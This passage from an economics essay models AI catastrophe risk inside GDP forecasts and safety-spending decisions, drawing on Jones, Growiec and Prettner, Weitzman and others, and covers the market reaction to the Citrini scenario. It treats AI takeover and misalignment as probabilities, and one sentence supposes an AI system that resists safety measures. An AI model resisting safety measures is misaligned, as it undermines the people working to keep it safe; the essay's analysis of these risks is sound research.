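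Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly about how dangerous delay is. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the old technology as safe, so delay means losing only some output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think existing technology may already be dangerous, so delay could mean losing lives too. Which view fits AI depends on how large the other risks to humanity are and whether better AI would reduce them.

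### Why growth and risk belong together

Growiec and Prettner put the boom and the extinction on the same path, because both need an AI takeover. They break the probability of doom into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ + p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to replace all human work arrives, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, p₃ is the chance that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ is the chance that an AI that starts with good goals cannot correct them later. With all four at 50%, the chance of doom is 19% and the chance of a safe explosion in growth is 6%. If the AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of each kind of failure, the chance of doom is 15% and the chance of a safe explosion in growth is 65%. The two sets of assumptions give similar chances of doom but very different growth forecasts.

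A forecaster who estimates growth and risk separately and then multiplies them assumes the two are unrelated. In the invented example below, output is 100 today. There is a 20% chance of a boom, in which output reaches 1,000 by 2050. Otherwise it reaches 150. The overall chance of a catastrophe that reduces output to zero is 10% in both columns.

| | Growth and risk unrelated | Boom more dangerous |
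|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in a boom | 10% | 42% |
| Chance of catastrophe without a boom | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of a boom without catastrophe | 18% | 11.6% |
| Mean output in 2050 | 288 | 234 |

Ignoring the link between a boom and catastrophe overstates mean output by 23%, because catastrophe is most likely in a boom, when output would otherwise be highest. It also understates the risk by a factor of four for people planning for a boom and overstates it by a factor of five for people planning for ordinary growth. If new evidence doubles the chance of a boom to 40%, the risk of catastrophe rises to 18% in the second column, but a forecaster who treats the two as unrelated leaves it at 10%.

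The LEAP experts forecast that rapid AI progress would make a catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely, which gives some support from outside the models for a positive link between growth and risk. But rapid AI progress is not the same as rapid growth, and the link could weaken or reverse over a longer period. In the time-of-perils model, a richer world eventually becomes safer. A forecast to 2050 should therefore usually assume a positive link, but a forecast for the next thousand years might not.

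### Numbers that nobody can estimate

None of these economists could estimate their most important numbers from data. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the 10% median risk in a survey of AI researchers, to include lesser disasters too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took their figure for today's hazard, 0.1%, from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy, and chose other values partly to make their chart clear. So these models are not independent evidence about the size of the risk.

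The effect of safety research is just as uncertain. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that can use its computing power to improve its systems, make them safer or serve customers. If development proceeds at full speed, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% while delaying progress by no more than a year.

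Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so the research has to halve the hazard almost six times. If all computing power went into it, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job about 17 months. With the delay, the company has 30 months. The plan is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. It may fail even above that level, because the company also needs computing power to develop its systems. Gan writes that nobody has measured this productivity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) likewise fits its value to a judgement about the risk.

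The AI's aims are also assumed. Growiec and Prettner decide in advance whether the AI cares about people and then work out what happens, so their model can't show how likely misalignment is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard formula includes no AI with aims. A system that resisted safety measures would make safety spending less effective, perhaps just when people spent the most, but the formula can't capture this because it holds β constant.

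The modellers mostly accept these limits. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and they call for careful measurement of AI's costs and benefits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if other plausible models overturn their result, only evidence can settle the matter. They defend modelling on the grounds that it forces people to state their beliefs and shows what follows from them. Two people who disagree about slowing AI down may find that they disagree about whether existing technology is safe, or about how quickly research reduces the danger.

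This is a good defence of using the models to reason. They also make mistakes easier to find, because anyone can check a formula and see, for example, how much the result depends on the starting level of consumption. But neither point justifies putting a model's output straight into a forecast. A forecaster who uses one of these models should run it with at least two hazard formulas and several values of γ, and publish the whole range of results. If the range is too wide to be useful, a fixed hazard rate for each level of AI progress is easier to explain and still links growth to danger.

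## Combining the branches and publishing the result

If each level of AI progress carries a fixed risk of catastrophe, a forecaster can combine the branches by multiplication. The output figures come from the survey of economists by Karger and colleagues. The economists' median growth forecasts imply US GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and $43.7 trillion all things considered. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance. The risks come from the LEAP experts, who put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress.

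### A forecast for 2050

A quick forecast might mistakenly use $43.7 trillion and the 1% risk for every future without rapid progress. The mistake, corrected below, affects the level of GDP much more than it affects the size of the loss. Each branch then splits in two, and the table shows the four results if a catastrophe reduces output to zero.

| Future | Probability | GDP in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
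| Rapid progress, no catastrophe | 14% × 95% = 13.3% | $54.7 trillion |
| Rapid progress, catastrophe | 14% × 5% = 0.7% | 0 |
| Other progress, no catastrophe | 86% × 99% = 85.14% | $43.7 trillion |
| Other progress, catastrophe | 86% × 1% = 0.86% | 0 |

If the forecaster ignores catastrophe, mean GDP is:

0.14 × 54.7 + 0.86 × 43.7 = $45.2 trillion

With catastrophe included, it is:

0.133 × 54.7 + 0.8514 × 43.7 = $44.5 trillion

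The mean falls by 1.7%. This is slightly more than the 1.56% chance of catastrophe because catastrophe is more likely in the branch with more output to lose. Spread over 25 years, the loss lowers annual growth by about 0.07 percentage points. If a catastrophe lowers output by only 10%, the mean falls by 0.17%, or about $80 billion. For losses between 20% and 65%, a range based on past disasters, the mean falls by 0.3% to 1.1%.

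The median of these four futures is $43.7 trillion with or without the catastrophe. Even if each branch were a very wide range of outcomes, including the catastrophe would lower the median by only about 0.7%.

The next table repeats the calculation with other probabilities. The 25% is the median answer of the AI safety leaders. They were asked about the risk from all causes up to 2100, so using their answer for the risk from AI by 2050 overstates their estimate.

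| Chance of catastrophe with rapid progress | Chance otherwise | Overall chance | Mean GDP if output falls to zero | Fall in the mean | Lost growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.56% | $44.5 trillion | 1.7% | 0.07 points |
| 5% | 0% | 0.7% | $44.9 trillion | 0.8% | 0.03 points |
| 25% | 0% | 3.5% | $43.3 trillion | 4.2% | 0.18 points |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | $33.9 trillion | 25% | 1.2 points |

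Only the last row would change how anyone reads a growth forecast. If the danger exists only in the rapid branch, even a one-in-four chance of total loss in that branch takes less than a fifth of a percentage point off annual growth. The overall chance of total loss by 2050 would have to be about 11% to take off half a point.

At the panel's probabilities, including a catastrophe barely changes a GDP forecast. The effect is less than a tenth of the ordinary disagreement between forecasts. The economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s is 2.5% a year, while the two institutional forecasts that Karger and colleagues found for the same years are 1.3% and 1.6%. Yet in a world of about 8.3 billion people, a 1.56% chance of extinction means an average of 130 million deaths. This isn't visible in the GDP forecast because a small chance of losing everything is counted the same as a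 certain loss of 1.7%, which an economy growing at 2.5% a year makes up in about eight months.

### How the combination goes wrong

The hurried version counts the boom twice. The $43.7 trillion comes from all-things-considered forecasts, which already include the 14% chance of rapid progress, but the hurried version treats it as the forecast for a world without rapid progress and then adds a rapid branch. The error is easy to spot because the weighted average of the branches should equal the all-things-considered forecast, and $45.2 trillion is well above $43.7 trillion. The mistake is tempting because Karger and colleagues call the lower figure the "unconditional scenario" in their summary, as if it were a separate future.

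One remedy is to work backwards. If the overall figure is $43.7 trillion and the rapid branch is $54.7 trillion, the remaining 86% must average:

(43.7 − 0.14 × 54.7) / 0.86 = $41.9 trillion

Karger and colleagues did something similar with each respondent's whole range of growth forecasts. Between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question and the year, gave such a wide range for rapid progress, and such a narrow one overall, that the range for the other futures would have needed a negative variance, which is impossible. The researchers dropped them from that part of the analysis. Some may have held inconsistent beliefs, but the curves the researchers fitted may also have been the wrong shape.

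A better remedy is to use the economists' forecasts for the other scenarios. Their median forecast for slow progress is growth of 2.0% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. For moderate progress, it is 2.6% in the late 2020s and 2.8% in the late 2040s. Extending these rates to 2050 in the same way as the published figures gives about $38.7 trillion for slow progress and $45.9 trillion for moderate progress. The average of the three branches, weighted by the economists' probabilities, is $44.3 trillion. The hurried version was too high by between $0.9 trillion and $1.5 trillion, depending on the remedy. Even the smaller error is more than the $0.8 trillion that including the catastrophe takes off the average.

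The loss from a catastrophe can also be counted twice. The economists were supposed to consider everything, so any who allowed for extinction had already lowered their forecasts, and subtracting an expected loss lowers them again. The overlap is probably small, because such worries barely change the median forecast, but the survey provides no way to measure it.

The forecaster also has to average levels of output, not growth rates. Suppose rapid progress meant growth of 10% a year for 25 years and every other outcome meant 2%. The average growth rate would be 3.1%, which would raise output to 2.2 times today's level. The average level is 2.9 times today's, because the boom compounds. Averaging growth rates therefore understates the effect of a boom, but with a catastrophe it exaggerates the effect to an absurd degree. If someone enters extinction as growth of −100% a year and averages it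 with the other rates, a 1.56% chance cuts mean growth from 2.6% to 1.0% and GDP in 2050 to about $30 trillion, a loss of a third when the correct figure is 1.7%. A forecast in which a small probability has an effect many times its own size probably contains this mistake.

Treating a median as a mean is a harder mistake to avoid, and the worked example makes it. Both of its GDP figures extend median growth rates, but the calculation multiplies them by probabilities as if they were means. The median economist's bad and good cases for annual growth were 1.0% and 4.0% for the late 2020s, and 0.4% and 5.0% for the late 2040s. An economy that followed the bad case throughout would produce about $28 trillion in 2050, and one that followed the good case about $71 trillion. The good outcome is further from the median than the bad one, which pulls the mean up. If the range is skewed in the way compounded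 growth usually is, the mean is about 7% above the median, or $46.6 trillion. That is an upper estimate, since few economies would follow the bad or good case for 25 years running. Even so, the correction could be several times the effect of the catastrophe, and in the opposite direction. The phrase "expected GDP" attached to a number that came from a median is a sign of this mistake.

The same band, from $28 trillion to $71 trillion, also shows how a chart can omit a catastrophe that the forecast includes. The band covers the middle 80% of outcomes, and a 1.56% chance of zero falls within the 10% below it. Including the catastrophe lowers the bottom of the band by only about $1 trillion. The zero would appear at the 1st percentile but not at the 2nd. A reader can check whether a band could omit an event by comparing the event's probability with the probability outside the band.

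The way a forecaster combines many people's answers also affects the result. For growth in the late 2020s with rapid progress, the economists' median bad and good cases are 1.2% and 5.5%. When Karger and colleagues instead pooled the economists' distributions into one, the top of the range rose to 6.4%, because pooling preserves disagreement between people, including a minority's worries that a median leaves out. They prefer medians for their main results, partly because other research has found that pooled forecasts tend to be less accurate.

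Finally, publishing a 2050 GDP figure of $44.48 trillion implies that GDP is known to within $10 billion, which is far more precise than the survey data allow. A growth forecast of 2.5% could be anything from 2.45% to 2.55% before rounding, and that alone changes GDP in 2050 by about $1 trillion. Sampling error is larger, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 3.0% for the median economist's growth forecast in the late 2040s. The survey asked about growth only at the two ends of the period, so the values for 2030 to 2045 are not forecasts but points on a straight line the researchers drew between them.

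The unit is also easy to get wrong. The $43.7 trillion figure seems to be in 2017 prices, which US statisticians use to publish real GDP. Growth of 2.5% a year for 25 years comes to 85%, so the calculation must have started from about $23.6 trillion, which fits those prices. Comparing $43.7 trillion with 2025 US GDP of $30.7 trillion, which is in 2025 prices, would give growth of only 42%.

Most of these problems barely change the percentage loss. If moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, the loss is 1.7% with the hurried figures and with either remedy, because errors in the level of GDP affect the forecasts with and without a catastrophe almost equally. Forecasters should therefore publish the loss as a separate line, so that readers don't have to subtract one rounded total from another.

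### A table fit to publish

The table below uses the economists' own forecast for each branch. The LEAP panel gave no risk estimate for moderate progress, so that row shows the range between the estimates for the other two branches.

| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | US GDP in 2050 without catastrophe | Chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | $39 trillion | 1% |
| Moderate | 47% | $46 trillion | Between 1% and 5% |
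| Rapid | 14% | $55 trillion | 5% |
| Weighted average | | $44 trillion | Roughly 2% to 4% |
| Reduction if a catastrophe ends all output | | Roughly 2% to 4% | |

A note under it might read:

> GDP is real, in 2017 prices. The probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress are averages from a survey of 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 (Karger and colleagues). GDP in each row extends the economists' median growth forecasts, so the weighted average is not a true mean. The chances of catastrophe are median answers from a different group, the LEAP expert panel, in May and June 2026. A catastrophe means AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, through misuse, accident or misalignment. The last row assumes the largest possible loss. The table does not separately account for smaller AI disasters, a takeover in which few people die, or catastrophes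 unrelated to AI.

The note is long because each sentence prevents a particular misreading. A newspaper will not print it, so the forecaster should also supply a sentence that can stand alone: "We expect US GDP of about $44 trillion in 2050, at 2017 prices, before subtracting 2% to 4% for the risk of an AI catastrophe." Otherwise, a journalist will write one and probably leave out the subtraction for catastrophe risk.

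One figure for each branch still leaves out most of the uncertainty. Karger and colleagues found that about 95% of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s lay within scenarios and only 5% between them. In the rapid branch, the results range from about $31 trillion in the economists' bad case to more than $100 trillion in their good case, and the bad case is poorer than the central case with slow progress. The survey didn't include such ranges for slow and moderate progress, so a forecaster who can collect them should add a column for them.

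### How readers take a scenario

Readers may treat a scenario as a prediction even when it is clearly labelled. On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", the scenario from the first section in which unemployment reaches 10.2% and share prices fall 38%. Its preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction" intended to prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely bad outcomes. It gives no probability. According to Axios, the social media post that launched it had 19 million views in a day.

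In the essay Citrini (2026), the AI systems are aligned with what their owners want, and the damage comes from everyone using them at once. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, while the displaced workers spend less, which pushes other companies to cut staff too. Citrini (2026) calls this a "feedback loop with no natural brake". The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, with invented headlines that carry future dates and the names of real news organisations. In one, from October 2026, shares in the software company ServiceNow drop by 18%, and in another, weekly claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000.

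On Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Software companies fell further, and IBM lost 13%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

#### Did the essay cause the fall?

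The best evidence that Citrini's essay moved the market is which shares fell. Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini's AI Scenario?* reports that DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone, all of which the essay names, lost at least 6%, and that Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo lost at least 4%. The whole market fell by about 1% that day. But Citrini chose companies that looked vulnerable to AI, so any bad news about AI might have lowered the same share prices.

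There was other news too. On the Friday, the Supreme Court had ruled against President Trump's tariffs, and over the weekend Trump announced new ones of 15%. Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears and revived tariff angst* attributes the fall in shares to both the ruling and fears about AI. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* adds that asset managers were already under pressure from reports about the lender Blue Owl, which may explain part of the fall at KKR, Blackstone and Apollo. The longer trend was also downward. The Bank for International Settlements' *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* describes how worries about AI spending and disruption weighed on highly priced technology shares well beyond that day.

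Commentators easily attach a price move to a story, as they did when IBM's shares plunged. The Business Times' *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is* includes the plunge in its account of how markets reacted to the essay. The *Stock Market Update* links it to news that Anthropic's Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old computer language. These can't both be the whole explanation, and we can't tell from the share price which is right.

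The timing is ambiguous too. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, notes that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose before the selling began. Investors could have read the essay overnight, so the delay is weak evidence against it being the cause, although traders may have reacted only once they saw how far it had spread. Fortune (2026) quotes the Financial Times' view that an expensive market was "looking for an excuse to fall". If so, the essay could have triggered the fall without being the reason shares were vulnerable.

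Shares fell after the essay was published, the companies it named fell by more than the market, and many people in finance blamed the essay. How much of the fall it caused is unknown. A better test would compare the named companies with similar ones that the essay left out, minute by minute as it spread.

The fall is also poor evidence that investors believed the story. If the essay caused the entire 1.0% drop in the S&P 500, and investors had previously given the 38% crash it describes no chance of happening, then raising their estimate to just under 3% would explain the drop. Some sellers may have still given the crash no chance but expected others to sell.

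#### What the missing probability did

Economists mostly answered the essay as if it were a forecast. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, argued that if AI makes some businesses much cheaper to run, prices fall and other people have more to spend, so total demand need not drop. Shearing (2026), in *On that AI "doom loop"*, agreed that one industry's lost revenue is its customers' saving. Shearing saw a danger if a few technology firms took the gains and saved them, but expected governments to tax and spend in response. Fortune (2026) describes a rebuttal by the trading firm Citadel Securities that relied on current economic data.

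Shearing complained that the essay overstated the "likely" costs of AI, but Citrini had never said how likely they were. Citrini could answer any criticism of the story's plausibility by pointing to the label, and the Business Times objects that this gave the writers room to make improbable claims without having to defend them vigorously. It also complains that the essay is unnervingly specific. The 10.2% unemployment rate was an assumption in a story, but the decimal place makes it look like the output of a model, which "about 10%" would not have done. A probability, even a rough one such as "less than 5%", would have given critics something to dispute and investors something to compare with their own view.

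Krugman compares the reaction with the response to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners despite occasional announcements that it was a drama. Both works imitated formats that people trust, a news bulletin and an investment memo, and a disclaimer may not overcome the impression that such a format creates. Anyone who publishes a story about misaligned AI should avoid invented headlines and give the scenario's probability, or say that nobody has estimated it, next to the most alarming number.

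Authors should also disclose what they stand to gain. Prof G Media reports that Shah confirmed his hedge fund had bet against businesses it expected AI to disrupt. The bet is consistent with sincere belief and doesn't show that he wrote the essay to move prices, but readers would want to know about it.

The Business Times cautions that people who have heard too many frightening scenarios may ignore a genuine warning. A forecaster can reduce that risk by testing a draft on a few dozen readers and asking what probability they think the publisher assigns to the event. If their answers are far from the intended probability, the wording needs revision.

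## Valuing the risk for a decision

A 1.56% chance of human extinction by 2050 lowers a forecast of mean GDP by only about as much as losing eight months of growth would. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, or how much risk to accept for faster growth, therefore needs to value lives as well as output.

### The value of a statistical life

US agencies infer the value of a statistical life from what people pay, or demand, for small changes in their own risk of death. The agencies rely mainly on wages in dangerous jobs, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds one in 10,000 to their yearly risk of death. On average, the added risk kills one of them a year, and together they receive an extra $10 million a year, so the value of a statistical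 life is $10 million. This is a price for small risks spread over many people, and it doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts American consumption at about $56,000 a person in 2023. If a life is worth $10 million, that is about 180 years of consumption, and removing a 1.56% risk of death is worth $156,000 a person, or 2.8 years of consumption. But the 1.56% is the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, not necessarily everyone. If it killed exactly a tenth, each person's risk of death would be 0.156%, and removing it would be worth 0.28 years of consumption. Across 330 million Americans, removing the risk would be worth about $51 trillion in the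 first case and $5 trillion in the second.

Both totals are probably too high, because the wage studies measure tiny risks. Nobody could pay 2.8 years of consumption at once, and people who had already given up a lot would be less willing to give up more. Today's adults would also lose fewer years of life if they died further in the future. For a risk ten years away, Jones lowers the value of a life from 180 years of consumption to about 120, partly because a 40-year-old would by then have 30 years left instead of 40.

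### How much danger faster growth would justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used the value of life to ask when society should stop using a dangerous but productive AI. In the simple model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using the AI raises consumption by a rate g and brings a chance δ of killing everyone. All the growth and danger arrive at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption for good. After T years of use:

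consumption c = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

Let u(c) be the yearly benefit that a person gets from consuming c, with death counted as zero, and let u′(c) be the benefit of one more dollar. Another year of AI adds g × c dollars to consumption, which is worth g × c × u′(c). It also brings a chance δ of losing u(c). Society should continue until the gain and the loss are equal:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

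Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it for the United States by spreading $10 million over 40 remaining years of life, which gives $250,000 a year, and dividing by annual consumption of $40,000. The result is about 6.

With growth of 10% and a yearly danger of 1%, g/δ is 10. Society should then use the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from 6. The table below shows how quickly that happens for different values of risk aversion (γ).

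| γ | Value of a year of life if consumption is c times today's | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the danger is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start, whatever the value of γ. A change of one percentage point in δ, which nobody can measure, therefore changes the recommendation from 40 years of AI to none. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

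The 2% cut-off also depends on the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption. With the 2025 paper's consumption figure of $56,000, a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption, which is below 5. Society should then use the AI for about five years if γ is 1, accepting a 10% chance of extinction, and for about one year if γ is 2, accepting a 2% chance.

Poorer people would accept more risk than rich ones, because extra consumption matters more to them. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. At a risk of 2% a year, that person would want to use the AI for about five years, while the average American in the original calculation would refuse it. Both would face the same risk of extinction, so no level of risk would suit everyone.

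### Why infinite wealth would not be worth much more

In Jones's model, as in Growiec and Prettner's, there is a limit to how well off money can make people if γ is above 1. If γ is 2, the yearly benefit is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. This is 6 today and always stays below 7, so no amount of wealth could raise it by more than a sixth.

Jones also considers a danger that society faces only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

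| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

These limits are far higher than the 0.28% that *The Economics of p(doom)* finds when γ is 1.5 and AI raises growth to 30%. Jones's formulas give about 14% in that case. The gap comes mostly from the value placed on life. The figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply a starting level of consumption that makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, about 70 times the value that Americans' choices suggest. Jones's starting point is easier to defend because it comes from observed behaviour.

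A high γ leads to caution except in the last column of the table, which assumes that AI halves the death rate and so raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, but extra years of life do not. Extinction is also a loss of years, so someone who cared only about the total number of years lived could accept a risk of up to 50% in exchange for doubling everyone's lifespan.

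Nobody knows whether AI would double lifespans, so the 29% is a poor guide to how much risk to accept. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people consider the extinction risk worse, and that their view could reduce the maximum acceptable risk.

The limits also come from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, but society could instead wait and make it safer. An online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of a pause for safety work. It also allows for economic growth from sources other than advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. Under Jones's formulas, if γ is 2 and growth would be 10%, adopting AI now at a 4% risk is better than never adopting it. But waiting would be better still if safety work could halve the risk to 2% in less than about 19 years.

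### How much to spend on safety

If companies are going to build the AI anyway, a government can still pay to make it safer. Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least that large, a similar sacrifice might make sense.

The comparison is suggestive at best. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, and the pandemic was short. People who stayed at home also protected themselves, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research gets only a tiny part of the benefit. The sacrifices people made in 2020 are therefore weak evidence that they would pay for AI safety voluntarily.

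A more general formula comes from setting the benefit of the last dollar spent on safety equal to the benefit of the last dollar consumed. If s is the share of GDP that goes to safety:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending on safety rises by 1%. Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so a country should spend almost 2% of GDP on safety.

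In the full model, effectiveness is no longer fixed, and each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending equal to one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $5 trillion a year for the United States, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

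| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |

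To allow for uncertainty about these numbers, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones now puts the right amount at 1% of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

In Jones's model, spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, that is the case when the risk is below about 0.25%. The LEAP experts' overall forecasts imply roughly a 0.8% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the best choice in the model would be to spend a large share of GDP to prevent it. If it killed only a tenth of people, the risk of death would be 0.08%, and the best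 choice would be to spend nothing.

#### Does the money work?

The weakest assumption is that more spending would make AI much safer, for which Jones has no data. In the random runs, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 99%, so safety spending works fairly well in the average run. With the other parameters at their baseline values, the optimal amount to spend is zero once that share drops below about 15%.

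That bar may be harder to clear than it seems, even with more than $30 trillion, because experienced researchers can't be trained quickly. At $1 million per researcher, $310 billion a year would pay for 310,000 researchers. Some research that makes AI safer might also make it more capable, and so bring the danger forward. If one company spends more on safety while its rivals race ahead, the total risk may hardly fall. Gilson reports that Jones compares this race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies make choices that seem sensible individually but together leave everyone worse off. One remedy Jones suggests is a tax on AI chips, which could pay for safety research.

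The model is therefore a good reason to find out what safety spending can achieve, but a less convincing basis for setting a budget. A government could raise spending in stages and stop if the additional research did not produce results.

### Do future generations have to count?

Some philosophers argue that extinction would be overwhelmingly bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't base policy on this argument, because many voters reject it and it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on reducing the risk than governments do now.

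Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They assume that it lowers by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. This saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

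About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion. The programme's benefits therefore exceed its costs even without counting future generations or foreigners. With less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, its benefits are more than 20 times its costs.

The calculation relies on the programme reducing the risk by 0.1 points, but it doesn't need an exact figure for the total risk. Shulman and Thornley defend the reduction by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. This is still a judgement, though a modest one, and it makes their programme more than 20 times as effective per dollar as the first spending in Jones's baseline.

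Shulman and Thornley also have a much smaller budget in mind for AI safety and governance, up to $10 billion over a decade, whereas 1% of GDP a year would come to more than $3 trillion over the same period. They estimated the cost of measures that a government could take now, while Jones calculated what would be worth spending if the money was as effective as he assumed.

Relying on citizens' own willingness to pay also partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that governments should not impose policies based on controversial beliefs. People can want protection from an early death without accepting an unusual moral theory, though they still have to accept someone's estimate of how much a policy would reduce the risk.

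### When the expected loss has no finite value

All these calculations multiply a probability by a finite loss. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that this can fail. Weitzman called this two-part result the dismal theorem.

Suppose a forecaster believes that future consumption growth follows a bell curve but has to estimate the curve's width from past data. The true curve may be wider than the data suggest, so the forecaster averages over many possible widths. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, which means that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data eliminates the fat tail.

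The second part is the value of an extra dollar, which in the standard utility formula rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If γ is 2, this value rises a hundredfold each time consumption falls by 90%. The invented example below multiplies this value by the probability of each loss.

| Consumption falls by | Benefit of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Chance with a thin tail | Benefit × chance | Chance with a fat tail | Benefit × chance |
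|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The total levels off at about 1.1 with the thin tail because the worst outcomes add little to it. With the fat tail, each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Taken literally, the fat-tail result means people should give up almost everything they have now to leave a little more for the worst possible future.

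Weitzman, who did not take infinity literally, got a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derived this minimum from the value of a statistical life. If γ is 2 and a life is worth 100 years of consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth 1,000 years of consumption per person, the minimum is 0.1%. In the fat-tailed example, moving from the higher minimum to the lower one raises the total from 11 to 111. The total therefore depends mostly on the minimum, and nobody knows its true value.

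#### Two replies

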